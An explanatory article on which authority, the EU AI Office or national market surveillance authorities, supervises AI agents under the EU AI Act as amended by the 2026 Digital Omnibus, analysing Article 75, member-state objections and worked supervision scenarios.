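# Who should supervise AI agents under the EU AI Act: the AI Office or national authorities?

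## How the 2024 Act divided an agent between two supervisors

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The Act has rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which companies build into many different products, and rules for AI systems, the finished applications that people use. The European Commission enforces the model rules through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market, enforce most of the system rules. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, usually with software tools and little human direction. It normally contains a GPAI model and is itself an AI system, so both the AI Office and national authorities can have a role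 in supervising it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving the AI Office a larger share of supervision, and in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how supervision is divided.

### One assistant, two layers

A user tells a travel-booking assistant that they need to be in Lisbon by noon on Tuesday for under €400. The assistant searches flights, compares hotels, pays, and puts the itinerary in a calendar. A language model interprets the request and picks the next step, but it can't book anything on its own. Somebody has built the rest of the assistant around it, including a chat window, connections to airlines and a payment service, and instructions about when to stop and ask. In the Act's terms, the language model is a GPAI model, and the whole assistant, including the model, is an AI system.

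An AI agent easily fits the Act's definition of an AI system. The text published by the Council of the European Union defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) examine each element of this definition and conclude that an agent satisfies them all. They also draw the consequence that matters most for supervision, which is that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulatory objects, and a different company may be responsible for each.

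The word "provider" applies to both models and systems, which causes some confusion. A provider is whoever develops a model or a system (or has one developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even for free. If a large AI company sells access to its model and a travel start-up builds the assistant on top, the AI company is the provider of the model and the start-up is the provider of the system. The start-up is specifically a downstream provider, because its system incorporates a model. A consultancy that gives the assistant to its staff for business trips is a deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. An employee who uses it at home to book a holiday is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. One company can hold all of these roles if it trains the model, builds the assistant and has its own staff use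 it.

The European Commission thinks agents do not need a legal category of their own. It explains why in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry in the question-and-answer pages of its AI Act help desk. The Act does not define "agent", and people use the term for quite different things, so the Commission describes only the typical agent, which contains at least a GPAI model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface. It concludes that the existing definitions of GPAI model and AI system are "sufficient to cover AI agents", and that the rules for models and systems apply to agents too. The Commission calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary at this stage" and adds that the AI Office may develop strategies for agents later if it sees a need. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues wrote that the AI Office had still issued no guidance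 specifically on agents or on autonomous tool use. There is little doubt, then, that the Act covers the travel assistant, but it is much less clear how the Act's various parts apply.

### Which duties attach to which layer

The Act regulates large-scale risk at the level of the model. Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) must assess and reduce the risks that those models could spread across the EU market. A model enters this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or if the European Commission designates it. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for designation, and providers must consider how the model behaves in agents when they manage its risks.

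*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes what this means in practice under the GPAI Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that spells out the model duties. Providers who follow it must test a model both with single questions and as part of an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over time. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The AI Office therefore sees test agents built by the model's provider even when it enforces only the model rules, but it does not see the start-up's assistant with its particular payment connection and instructions.

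All the rules for the finished assistant belong to the system layer. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, and the Commission singles out harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities as the ones relevant to agents. A provider may need to design safeguards against them from the start. Article 50 requires transparency if the agent is meant to interact with people or generate content, as the travel assistant is. Chapter III adds much heavier duties, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, but only for high-risk AI systems, and those duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

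Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the layers can be kept apart like this. A model's provider cannot foresee every risk that appears once somebody else connects the model to tools, and the downstream provider depends on the model's provider for knowledge of how the model behaves. Model providers must give downstream companies the information they need to comply, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider that duty too limited to support the human oversight the Act requires for high-risk systems. They base their argument on the text of the law and how agents work, and no enforcement case supports it yet. Still, the two supervisors would most need to talk to each other where these responsibilities meet.

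### Why a many-purpose agent is hard to classify

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by EU product law, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside assessment (Annex I). It is also high-risk if its intended use is on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III), which includes recruitment but not booking flights. Nannini and colleagues point out that the vast majority of agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, and that the legal result depends on what the agent does and to whom. In their classification, an ordinary customer-service agent has transparency duties under the Act, an agent that ranks job applicants is fully high-risk, and an accounting agent becomes high-risk once it evaluates somebody's creditworthiness.

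This works well enough for a product with one job. But an assistant that can read email, open documents and manage a calendar could sort CVs one day and book trains the next, with no change to its software. The Act classifies by "intended purpose", which means the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Gardhouse and colleagues considered it unsettled whether a provider could stay out of the high-risk class by describing its agent modestly, or whether authorities could look at how people actually use it. They also cite a study by the AppliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 AI uses. That study dates from March 2023, before negotiators had agreed the final text, so the figure is at best a rough guide to the Act as it stands, though classification remains difficult.

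In May 2026, the European Commission tried to settle the question in a consultation draft, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a provider that presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses is taken to intend those uses as well. The system is then high-risk, particularly where its capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples and marketing suggest them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

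DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, says the result effectively presumes that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It warns that providers may find this classification hard to avoid, because many advertise general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research or public administration. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) reports that, also under the draft, the Commission would classify agents and the decision-making system they feed data into as one AI system.

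The Act separates intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the Commission's draft repeats that misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Yet the draft would also count foreseeable high-risk uses as intended when the provider has not ruled them out. The two statements are compatible only because the provider's own materials determine which uses are intended. A customer who screens job applicants with the start-up's assistant is misusing it if the start-up sells it strictly for travel and says so everywhere, but is using it as intended if the start-up advertises help with any office task.

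In the first of those cases, the customer can also acquire the duties of a provider under Article 25, which covers companies that change a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider makes the first classification, under the supervision of the competent market surveillance authority. The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding; only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

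### Who enforced what under the 2024 text

For the model, Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which covers GPAI models, and tells it to entrust the work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). National bodies therefore cannot fine the maker of a GPAI model for breaking the model rules. The AI Office is not a legally separate agency, and the Act's references to it mean the Commission. Lawmakers said they wanted to make the best use of centralised expertise and of synergies at Union level (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 162*). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also describes the AI Office as having sole authority over these provisions.

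The Act made national authorities the default supervisors of the system. Article 70 requires each Member State to designate its authorities and, if it appoints several market surveillance authorities, to name one as the single point of contact. States chose quite different bodies. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page lists the cybersecurity agency as the contact for Italy, a consumer protection body for Latvia and the communications regulator for Lithuania.

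Article 74 applies the EU's ordinary market surveillance law to AI by treating every AI system as a product. It assigns some high-risk systems to specialist authorities. The financial supervisor oversees a bank's credit-scoring agent, and the authority that already supervises a regulated product oversees an agent inside it. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar guarantees of independence, oversee certain systems for police, border control and the courts. For high-risk systems, the authorities can demand the provider's documentation and data sets, and the source code if other means of checking have failed. If a high-risk system presents a serious risk in two or more Member States, they can propose joint investigations with each other or with the Commission.

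Article 75(1) made an exception to this. Its original wording, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority to supervise an AI system built on a GPAI model where "the model and the system are developed by the same provider". According to Recital 161, in Mishcon de Reya's version, the aim was to avoid overlapping competences, and national authorities remain responsible "in all other cases".

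If the AI company that trained the model also built the travel assistant, the AI Office supervised both. If the start-up built the assistant on the AI company's model, the AI Office supervised the model and a national authority supervised the assistant, although a user might not be able to tell the two assistants apart. Supervision depended on whether the same provider had developed both the model and the system, not on how much harm the agent could do. The AI Office supervised a model developer's harmless trip planner, while a national authority supervised a recruitment agent that a downstream provider had built on the same model.

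The 2024 wording left two points unsettled. It gave the AI Office "powers" but did not take any away from national authorities. The idea of a complete transfer comes from the recital, and a recital helps to interpret a law but does not create rules. The word "exclusively" first appeared in the amended paragraph of July 2026. The 2024 paragraph also did not mention corporate groups, so it was open to argument whether a parent company that trained the model and a subsidiary that built the agent were the "same provider".

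### The two bridges between the authorities

When an agent does harm, the cause may lie in the model, a tool, the settings, or how these interacted, and Gardhouse and colleagues expect investigators to have trouble telling which. The 2024 Act gave the supervisors two main ways to work across the layers, in paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article 75, and both remain in force as written. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex replaces the article's heading and paragraph 1 and inserts paragraphs 1a to 1e and 2a, but leaves paragraphs 2 and 3 alone. Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the whole Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still has both paragraphs, and the European Commission's *Article 75* page, which labels every new or amended passage, has no label on either.

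Article 75(2) covers general-purpose AI systems, which are built on a GPAI model and can serve many purposes, if deployers can use them directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the Act's requirements, it must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate compliance, and must inform the other national authorities and the European AI Board, where the Member States sit. This test of possible use is on its face wider than the intended-purpose test for high-risk classification, so an agent whose provider has carefully excluded recruitment might still qualify for joint evaluation. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not specify who decides if the two authorities disagree.

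Article 75(3) lets a national authority ask the AI Office for information about a model that it cannot get itself. For example, the authority might suspect that the underlying model is the reason a start-up's recruitment agent ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The start-up did not train the model, so it can hand over only the information it has. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts and still cannot finish its investigation, it may send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then supply the information it considers relevant without delay, and within 30 days at the latest. The AI Office therefore decides what the authority sees, even though the authority is the one that knows the case.

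The 30-day route is also limited to investigations of high-risk AI systems. If the travel assistant is not high-risk, an authority could not use the route to investigate whether the assistant manipulates its customers, which is a matter for Article 5. Under Article 88(2), the authority could instead ask the Commission to use its powers over the model's provider where that is necessary and proportionate to help the authority in its work. Article 88(2) sets no deadline for a reply.

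## The case for central and for national supervision, 2025 to mid-2026

In 2025, policy researchers and lawyers began to work out how the Act applied to agents, but they wrote little about who should supervise them. In November, the European Commission proposed changing Article 75, and governments started to argue about which authority should supervise which systems. That debate concerned AI systems in general rather than agents.

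### What analysts said about agents

Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wrote *Ahead of the Curve*, a report on how the Act governs agents. It came out in early June 2025, when Werner (2025) covered it in *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents*. Staes-Polet (2025) had presented the draft that April in a talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*. He described an agent as a GPAI model with "scaffolding" around it, software that lets the model reason in steps and use tools.

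The report collects measures from the literature and expert interviews, links them to articles of the Act, and assigns them to model providers, system providers and deployers. To identify risks, for example, the model provider maps the general ways an agent could cause harm, the system provider works out more specific scenarios, and the deployer may only have to fill in a form. The division is based on each party's expertise, resources and information. Staes-Polet put particular responsibility on model providers because of their resources and technical expertise. He was referring both to agents that a company such as OpenAI builds on its own model and to agents that others build on it, such as AutoGPT.

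He drew no conclusion about supervisors, and his argument supports centralisation less than it might seem to. The AI Office already supervises the companies he gives the most responsibility. System providers and deployers have duties that depend on a particular use, and his reasoning does not require the AI Office to check those too. Some risks are also not clearly any one company's responsibility. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that several agents can cause harm by interacting even if no single output is harmful, and that the GPAI Code of Practice gives no guidance on mitigating this.

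In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS concedes that a single regulator would be easier, but argues that it is impossible because AI is in every sector. CMS argues that nobody can any longer supervise banks, insurers, the police or the makers of regulated products without supervising their use of AI. It also expects the limits of the AI Office's powers to be hard to draw. It singles out agentic AI, warning of "difficult problems" where the company that made the model also supplies the agent. CMS does not describe these problems, but its argument suggests one. If a model developer sells banks an agent that scores borrowers, the AI Office might be responsible for supervising it under the same-provider rule, but so might the financial supervisor, because the agent is used in banking.

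The figure of 2,000 needs care because CMS appears to have taken it from the Commission's lists of product authorities. These lists span 38 categories of goods, including some that Annex I does not cover, such as tobacco, crystal glass and textile labelling. CMS's examples include the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira, which are unlikely to investigate a general AI office assistant. CMS separately counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can demand documents under Article 77 but are not market surveillance authorities. Agents outside regulated products can have far fewer supervisors. A Spanish draft law that CMS describes would have one agency enforce most of the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the high-risk rules for several areas, including employment.

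### What the Commission proposed and why

The Commission presented its proposal on 19 November 2025. A draft from 31 October, described in Agence Europe's *With its ‘Digital Omnibus’, Commission wants to reopen GDPR*, already aimed to centralise how the Act was applied and to strengthen the AI Office. The final proposal kept the same-provider rule but made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for the systems under it, except those related to Annex I products, which would stay with the sectoral authorities. The AI Office would also supervise any AI system that was, or was built into, a very large online platform or search engine. These are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. A shopping agent inside a very large marketplace would therefore come under the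 AI Office, regardless of who made its model.

For same-provider systems, the European Commission said only briefly that it wanted to strengthen governance and clarify the AI Office's role. It gave a fuller case for platforms, saying that it already enforced the DSA against them and would enforce the rules for the GPAI models inside them, so it wanted to apply all these rules coherently. The risk assessments and audits that the DSA requires would be the starting point for examining a platform's AI systems. The Commission estimated that its new tasks would need 53 posts, and argued that Member States would save money because they would no longer supervise these systems.

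None of these reasons concerns agents. Agentic AI appears elsewhere in the proposal, as a code in a list that classifies what outside assessment bodies are qualified to assess. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. Sweden later objected that such changes, especially those affecting national authorities, would normally require a careful assessment. The criticism is fair, since the Commission could have compared the two choices of supervisor.

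The Commission also wanted to define the AI Office's enforcement powers, including fines, in a later implementing act, which is secondary law that it adopts itself. Governments preferred to settle more of this in the Act. According to the Council of the EU's January note, *Omnibus VII* (2026), the Council's Presidency drafted new articles on investigations and judicial authorisation, modelled partly on the DSA. The Presidency also removed AI systems in critical infrastructure from the AI Office's remit. Estonia still thought the draft left the Commission too much room, arguing that legislators themselves must decide essential matters such as investigative powers and penalties.

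### Knowledge of models and knowledge of sectors

Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes 226 pages of comments from national delegations in February 2026 as a sign that governments wanted to regain control over the text. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which contains comments from 21 Member States later that month, shows more mixed opinion on Article 75. Spain had no objection to the AI Office's exclusive competence, Slovakia welcomed the provisions that involved national authorities, and France reserved its position. Governments' objections to Article 75 concerned AI systems generally and did not single out agents.

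Germany supported central supervision of AI on very large platforms and wanted the AI Office to oversee the systems of companies that provide GPAI models with systemic risk, except in Annex I products. It recognised that this could relieve national authorities. But it did not want the AI Office to displace established sectoral supervisors, and asked for an exception for systems that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Ireland asked who would supervise a credit-scoring system if one company had built both the system and its model, since Article 74 assigns credit-scoring systems to financial supervisors. The Netherlands feared that an AI Office without knowledge of the field would impose unnecessary burdens on providers and deployers.

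*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024), an academic study of the Act's institutions, offers some support for this view. It notes that banks have used machine-learning models for decades and that banking authorities have significant experience in testing and supervising them. But it warns that Member States may fund their authorities unequally, which could delay investigations and make enforcement uneven. Poland, though critical of the proposal, acknowledged that central supervision had technical and organisational advantages.

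An investigation into a lending agent could easily need expertise from both the AI Office, which may understand why the model treats two applicants differently, and the financial supervisor, which knows what a bank may lawfully consider. Article 75(3) already gives national authorities limited access to information about the model while letting them keep the case. The need for technical expertise is therefore a better argument for faster and wider information sharing than for giving the AI Office exclusive competence.

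### Police, courts and the Commission's independence

The Netherlands also worried that if a ministry, police force or court used a system within the AI Office's remit, officials from Brussels might inspect it on site. The Dutch government therefore wanted the AI Office to supervise only the duties of providers. It also asked for exceptions for critical infrastructure, public benefits, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes. Poland feared that supervising public institutions would give the Commission access to the personal data of millions of people.

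Austria objected on grounds of independence. It argued that market surveillance authorities learn a great deal about the organisations they supervise, so one that supervises the police or the courts must be outside the chain of command. It believed no EU authority could meet that condition, least of all one so clearly tied to political functions. Austria also noted that a police force could come under the same-provider rule by developing its own GPAI model and building a system on it.

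Austria wanted national authorities to enforce the prohibitions in Article 5 as well. It argued that market surveillance weighs risks, while some fundamental rights need protection however unlikely the harm. This argument is weaker, because national market surveillance authorities work within the same framework.

Like Austria, Novelli and colleagues worried about political influence in Brussels, and they had raised the question of independence before the proposal existed. The AI Office belongs to the Commission department for digital policy, whose management plan guides the Office's priorities and resources. They discussed turning the Office into a separate agency, like the European Food Safety Authority. It would have more freedom from the Commission's political agenda, but it could become isolated from the other EU institutions or drift away from their aims. Novelli and colleagues also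 saw a danger in leaving everything to national authorities, because a government in a country where democracy is in decline could use AI surveillance to stifle legitimate protest. European oversight may then be necessary.

Spain objected that the Commission, under its own proposal, would both assess certain high-risk systems before they went on the market and supervise them afterwards. If one later caused harm, the Commission would have to investigate a product it had approved. Spain wanted the Commission to meet the requirements that apply to other assessment bodies, though it did not treat this as non-negotiable. The objection holds even if the Commission is politically independent, because the conflict comes from combining the two tasks.

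The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also issued an opinion on the proposal, Joint Opinion 1/2026. In its January note, the Presidency aligned two sets of changes with this opinion. One tightened the conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, and the other confirmed that bodies protecting fundamental rights would keep their existing powers. The Presidency did not link its changes to Article 75 to the opinion. But the second set of changes matters for agents, because a data protection authority could still demand information from a company under data protection law even if the AI Office had exclusive competence under the AI Act.

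### Uniform decisions and local cases

If many authorities apply the same law, they may interpret it differently. Novelli and colleagues consider the Act poorly equipped to handle this, because the European AI Board cannot settle disputes between national authorities with binding decisions. The European Data Protection Board can do so in data protection, and that power mattered in disputes over how the Irish authority treated large technology companies based in Ireland. CMS was more optimistic because Article 81 lets the Commission review a national measure if the Commission or another Member State objects. CMS hoped this would solve most harmonisation problems, though not in the first years.

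Ireland wanted to keep a role for the country where a platform is established. It proposed that the AI Office act on platforms only if that country's authority had not acted on the same infringement. It also urged caution about further centralisation until there had been time to judge how well the DSA's division of powers worked. Estonia wanted to limit the AI Office to cases with a cross-border element. That would probably exclude few agents from large model developers, since companies usually offer online assistants in many Member States.

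The argument for local supervision is partly practical. Novelli and colleagues observe that enforcement often requires a local presence. In 2024 they also thought it unclear whether people harmed by an AI system could complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 85 does provide for complaints, and the Presidency's draft allowed the AI Office to open an investigation after receiving one, so a complainant could reach the AI Office directly.

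National authorities might still learn of a problem late. Portugal asked how reports of serious incidents would reach them if providers reported to the AI Office, and Slovakia wanted them to be able to raise concerns without waiting for the AI Office to ask. The Council later added a duty for the AI Office to pass such reports on promptly, but only to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If an agent made by a company in Dublin harmed somebody in Lisbon, the report would go to the Irish authority.

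### Should the developer determine the supervisor?

Germany also called the same-provider rule arbitrary, because the supervisor would depend on who had developed the model, regardless of the system's risk. It expected fragmented oversight as a result. The 2024 text already had this weakness, and the Commission's reasons do not resolve the objection. The Commission's argument from coherence is strongest for very large platforms, where it already enforces another law against the same company.

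Some governments also expected the AI Office's share to grow, though for opposite reasons. Germany and the Netherlands thought that more organisations would develop GPAI models and so bring their own systems under the AI Office. Poland thought that if a few companies came to dominate the market, most supervision could in practice move to Brussels. Austria argued that high-risk systems could not fall under the AI Office, because a general-purpose system has no specific intended purpose. But Article 75(1) applies to any AI system built on a GPAI model from the same provider, which could include an agent sold only for recruitment.

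Poland pointed out that a company could exploit the uncertainty about corporate groups by placing its model and its agent in separate legal entities. The Presidency's second draft addressed this by covering providers within the "same undertaking". Czechia and Italy found the term unclear, and Italy suggested "group" instead, because authorities might otherwise disagree about which of them was competent.

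The Dutch government raised the most serious practical objection. If the AI Office had exclusive competence and decided not to pursue a case, a national authority could not step in, even if it suspected a breach. National authorities can neglect cases too, but exclusive competence would make supervision depend entirely on one office's priorities and capacity.

### How Parliament and the Council responded

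Parliament and the Council entered their negotiations with different answers to these objections.

| | Commission's proposal | Parliament's position | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's competence | Exclusive | Powers to supervise and enforce, without exclusivity | Exclusive |
| Link between model and system | Same provider | Same provider or same group of undertakings | Same provider or same undertaking |
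| Exceptions to the same-provider rule | Annex I products | Annex I products; critical infrastructure | Annex I products; critical infrastructure; systems that police, border authorities or certain financial institutions provide; administration of justice |
| Very large platforms and search engines | AI Office alone | AI Office; the authority in the provider's home state may act if the Commission has not opened proceedings | AI Office alone |
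| Deployers | No separate rule | No separate rule | Only deployers that are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking |

Parliament kept the list of exceptions short but removed the word "exclusively". This appeared to answer the Dutch objection, since a national authority would have kept its power to act. It also risked parallel investigations of the same agent, and Parliament set out when a national authority could step in for platforms but not for other cases. Its rule for platforms resembled Ireland's idea but reversed the order, so that the Commission would go first.

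The Council kept the AI Office's exclusive role but added exceptions that gave Germany and Austria part of what they had asked for. The finance exception covered systems that financial institutions provide themselves, but Germany had wanted one for all credit-scoring and insurance systems, whoever made them. Under the Council's text, the AI Office would supervise a lending agent that an AI company built on its own model, and a national authority would supervise the bank that used it. The Council did not adopt Austria's exception for the Article 5 prohibitions or Estonia's limit to cross-border cases.

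In May 2026, negotiators reached a provisional agreement that kept the AI Office's exclusive competence. Member States' ambassadors approved it on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026).

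## Which authority is competent for which agent since July 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. The AI Office's exclusive competence has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital legislation. The amended Article 75 on EUR-Lex does not mention agents. Which authority supervises an agent depends on who developed the model and the system, what the system is for, and whether it is part of a very large platform.

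### Article 75(1), clause by clause

Point (a) makes the AI Office exclusively competent for an AI system based on a GPAI model if the same provider developed both. It now also applies if the system and the model have different providers that belong to the same undertaking, so a company can't change its supervisor by moving its agent into a subsidiary. According to Recital 31 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators wanted the supervision of these systems to be coherent with that of the models, given the systems' reach.

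The Digital Omnibus did not add a definition of "undertaking". CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) paraphrases it as a corporate group. In EU competition law the word means a single economic unit, such as a parent and the subsidiaries it controls, and it probably means the same here. A wholly owned subsidiary would then be part of the same undertaking as its parent. If the model's developer holds a minority stake in a start-up, whether the two form one undertaking would depend on how much control the stake brings.

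Point (a) has four exceptions, which stay with national authorities even if one company made both the model and the system:

- systems related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
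- systems for the administration of justice in point 8 of Annex III

It is unclear whether the third exception's condition, that a system fall under Article 74(6), applies to all three groups or only to financial institutions. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, Article 74(6) covers only regulated financial institutions' high-risk systems that are directly connected with financial services, while police and border systems are in Article 74(8). If the condition applied to all three groups, the exception would never apply to police and border authorities, so the drafters more likely meant it for financial institutions alone. Recital 31 supports this reading, since it justifies the exceptions by existing sectoral supervision. Whether the exception covers Austria's example of a police force with its own model depends on which reading is correct.

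The exception also depends on who provides the system. A model developer that sells an investigation agent to the police is not a law enforcement authority, so this exception does not remove the agent from the AI Office's supervision. If a bank built a recruitment agent on its own GPAI model, the AI Office would probably supervise the agent, because hiring staff is not a financial service.

Point (b) covers AI systems that are, or are built into, a designated very large platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model. The four exceptions do not apply, because they are part of point (a).

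The last part of the paragraph limits exclusive competence to providers of these systems and to deployers that are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking. All other deployers stay under national supervision. The European Data Protection Supervisor instead oversees the systems that EU institutions use.

### One recruitment agent, four suppliers

An agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and invites the best to an interview will be subject to the high-risk duties from 2 December 2027. Until then, supervisors can enforce the prohibitions and the transparency rules against it. The table applies Article 75(1) to four versions of this agent. The fourth column shows the result if the same supplier instead sells an agent that keeps an electricity grid stable. "National" means the competent market surveillance authority.

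| Who supplies the agent | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the agent's provider: recruitment | Supervisor of the agent's provider: critical infrastructure | Supervisor of an independent employer or grid operator that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The model's developer | AI Office | AI Office | National | National |
| (b) The developer's subsidiary | AI Office | AI Office | National | National |
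| (c) A start-up that buys access to the model | AI Office | National | National | National |
| (d) Any provider, if the agent is integrated into a designated platform | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office | National |

When an employer buys a hiring agent from the company that developed the agent's model, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer. If the agent rejects older applicants, the AI Office can examine how the developer designed and tested it, while the national authority examines whether the employer used it properly. If the developer uses the agent to hire its own staff, the AI Office supervises the company as both developer and user.

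The Commission never proposed to take over supervision of agents like the start-up's in row (c), and it told governments so in a presentation to the Council of the European Union.

The national authority in row (c) may also gain some power over the model's developer. Under the amended Article 25(4), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus also introduced fines for breaching this duty. The AI Office's exclusive powers over GPAI models cover Chapter V, but Article 25 is in Chapter III. It therefore seems that a national authority could act against a model developer that refuses to make such an agreement, although the Act does not say so expressly.

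Row (d) becomes complicated if, for example, a professional network that the Commission has designated as a very large platform integrates a start-up's recruitment agent. If the network had the agent developed and offers it under its own name, the network is the provider and the AI Office supervises it. If the agent carries the start-up's name and the network only uses it, the network is a deployer outside the start-up's undertaking. On the wording of Article 75(1), the AI Office would then supervise the start-up, while a national authority would supervise the platform's duties as a deployer. This fits poorly with recital 32, which bases central supervision on the platforms' reach and the Commission's existing role under the DSA.

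### When the agent helps to run a power grid

If the agent is used for critical infrastructure instead of recruitment, only two answers in the table change. Supervision of the model's developer and of its subsidiary moves from the AI Office to a national authority. The start-up and the grid operator remain under national supervision, and the AI Office still supervises the model. Row (d) stays the same because the exception for critical infrastructure does not apply to platforms, though few companies are likely to integrate a grid agent into a platform.

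Not every agent an electricity company uses falls under the exception. Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components, and the Digital Omnibus narrowed that term. A system that serves only efficiency, convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. So if a model developer sells one agent that plans the repair crews' working hours and another that disconnects parts of an overloaded grid, the AI Office would probably supervise the first and a national authority the second.

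It is harder to determine which authority is competent for a general-purpose agent. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, such an agent could count as a critical infrastructure system if its provider does not consistently exclude that use. The exception in Article 75(1) applies to whole systems, not to individual uses. Read literally, it would let a model developer move its office assistant out of the AI Office's supervision by failing to rule out its use as a safety component in a power grid. The legislators can hardly have wanted this, but nothing in Article 75(1) splits competence by use, which would have avoided the problem.

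### Agents with several models or a modified one

CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, notes that many companies now combine several models and services, which does not fit well with the Act's assumptions about who supplies what to whom. An agent might use one company's model to plan, another's to read documents and a third's to write code, and choose between them for each task.

If a start-up builds such an agent and owns none of the models, no model comes from the same provider as the system. Under Article 75(1), a national authority therefore supervises the agent, and the AI Office supervises all the models. The national authority may have to ask for information about several models to find out which one caused a fault.

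The difficult case is a model developer whose recruitment agent uses its own model for most tasks and a competitor's model for the rest. Article 75(1) refers to systems based on "general-purpose AI models" in the plural, but then requires that "the model and the system" have the same provider. This wording permits at least two readings:

- One model from the agent's provider is enough. The AI Office would then supervise the whole agent, which suits the aim of coherence, since it already supervises that company's model. But a company could add a small model of its own to an agent that otherwise runs on a competitor's, and so choose the AI Office as its supervisor.
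- All the models must come from the agent's provider. This keeps the AI Office's competence narrow, but a company could escape it by sending a few requests to somebody else's model.

A test based on which model does most of the agent's work would prevent both manoeuvres and is probably the most sensible solution, but it has no basis in the Act's wording. It would also need a fixed point of reference, such as the agent's design when it goes on the market, because each model's share of the work can change from day to day. Article 75 has no procedure for settling disagreements between the AI Office and a national authority over which of them is competent.

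A start-up can also become the provider of a model by modifying one. *Agents and the EU Act*, a page by the security company Netskope, quotes the test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models. A company counts as the provider of a modified model if modifying it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, the start-up would have to use more than 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model a little further on its own examples, takes far less. A start-up that fine-tunes a model for recruitment therefore remains a downstream provider with a national supervisor.

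Above the threshold, the start-up would be the provider of both the modified model and the agent. Article 75(1) would then seem to make the AI Office its only supervisor under the Act, as it does for the developer in row (a). The AI Office would already supervise the start-up's duties for the modified model, so the reason for central supervision applies here too, even though another company did most of the training and is arguably the model's real developer. This reading of Article 75(1) is an inference, because the guidelines concern the duties for models and do not bind the courts. If it is right, a long training run would change the start-up's supervisor even if its customers noticed no difference in the agent.

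### How the authorities must work together

Even where the AI Office has exclusive competence, the new paragraphs of Article 75 require national authorities to assist it and give them some rights to information in return.

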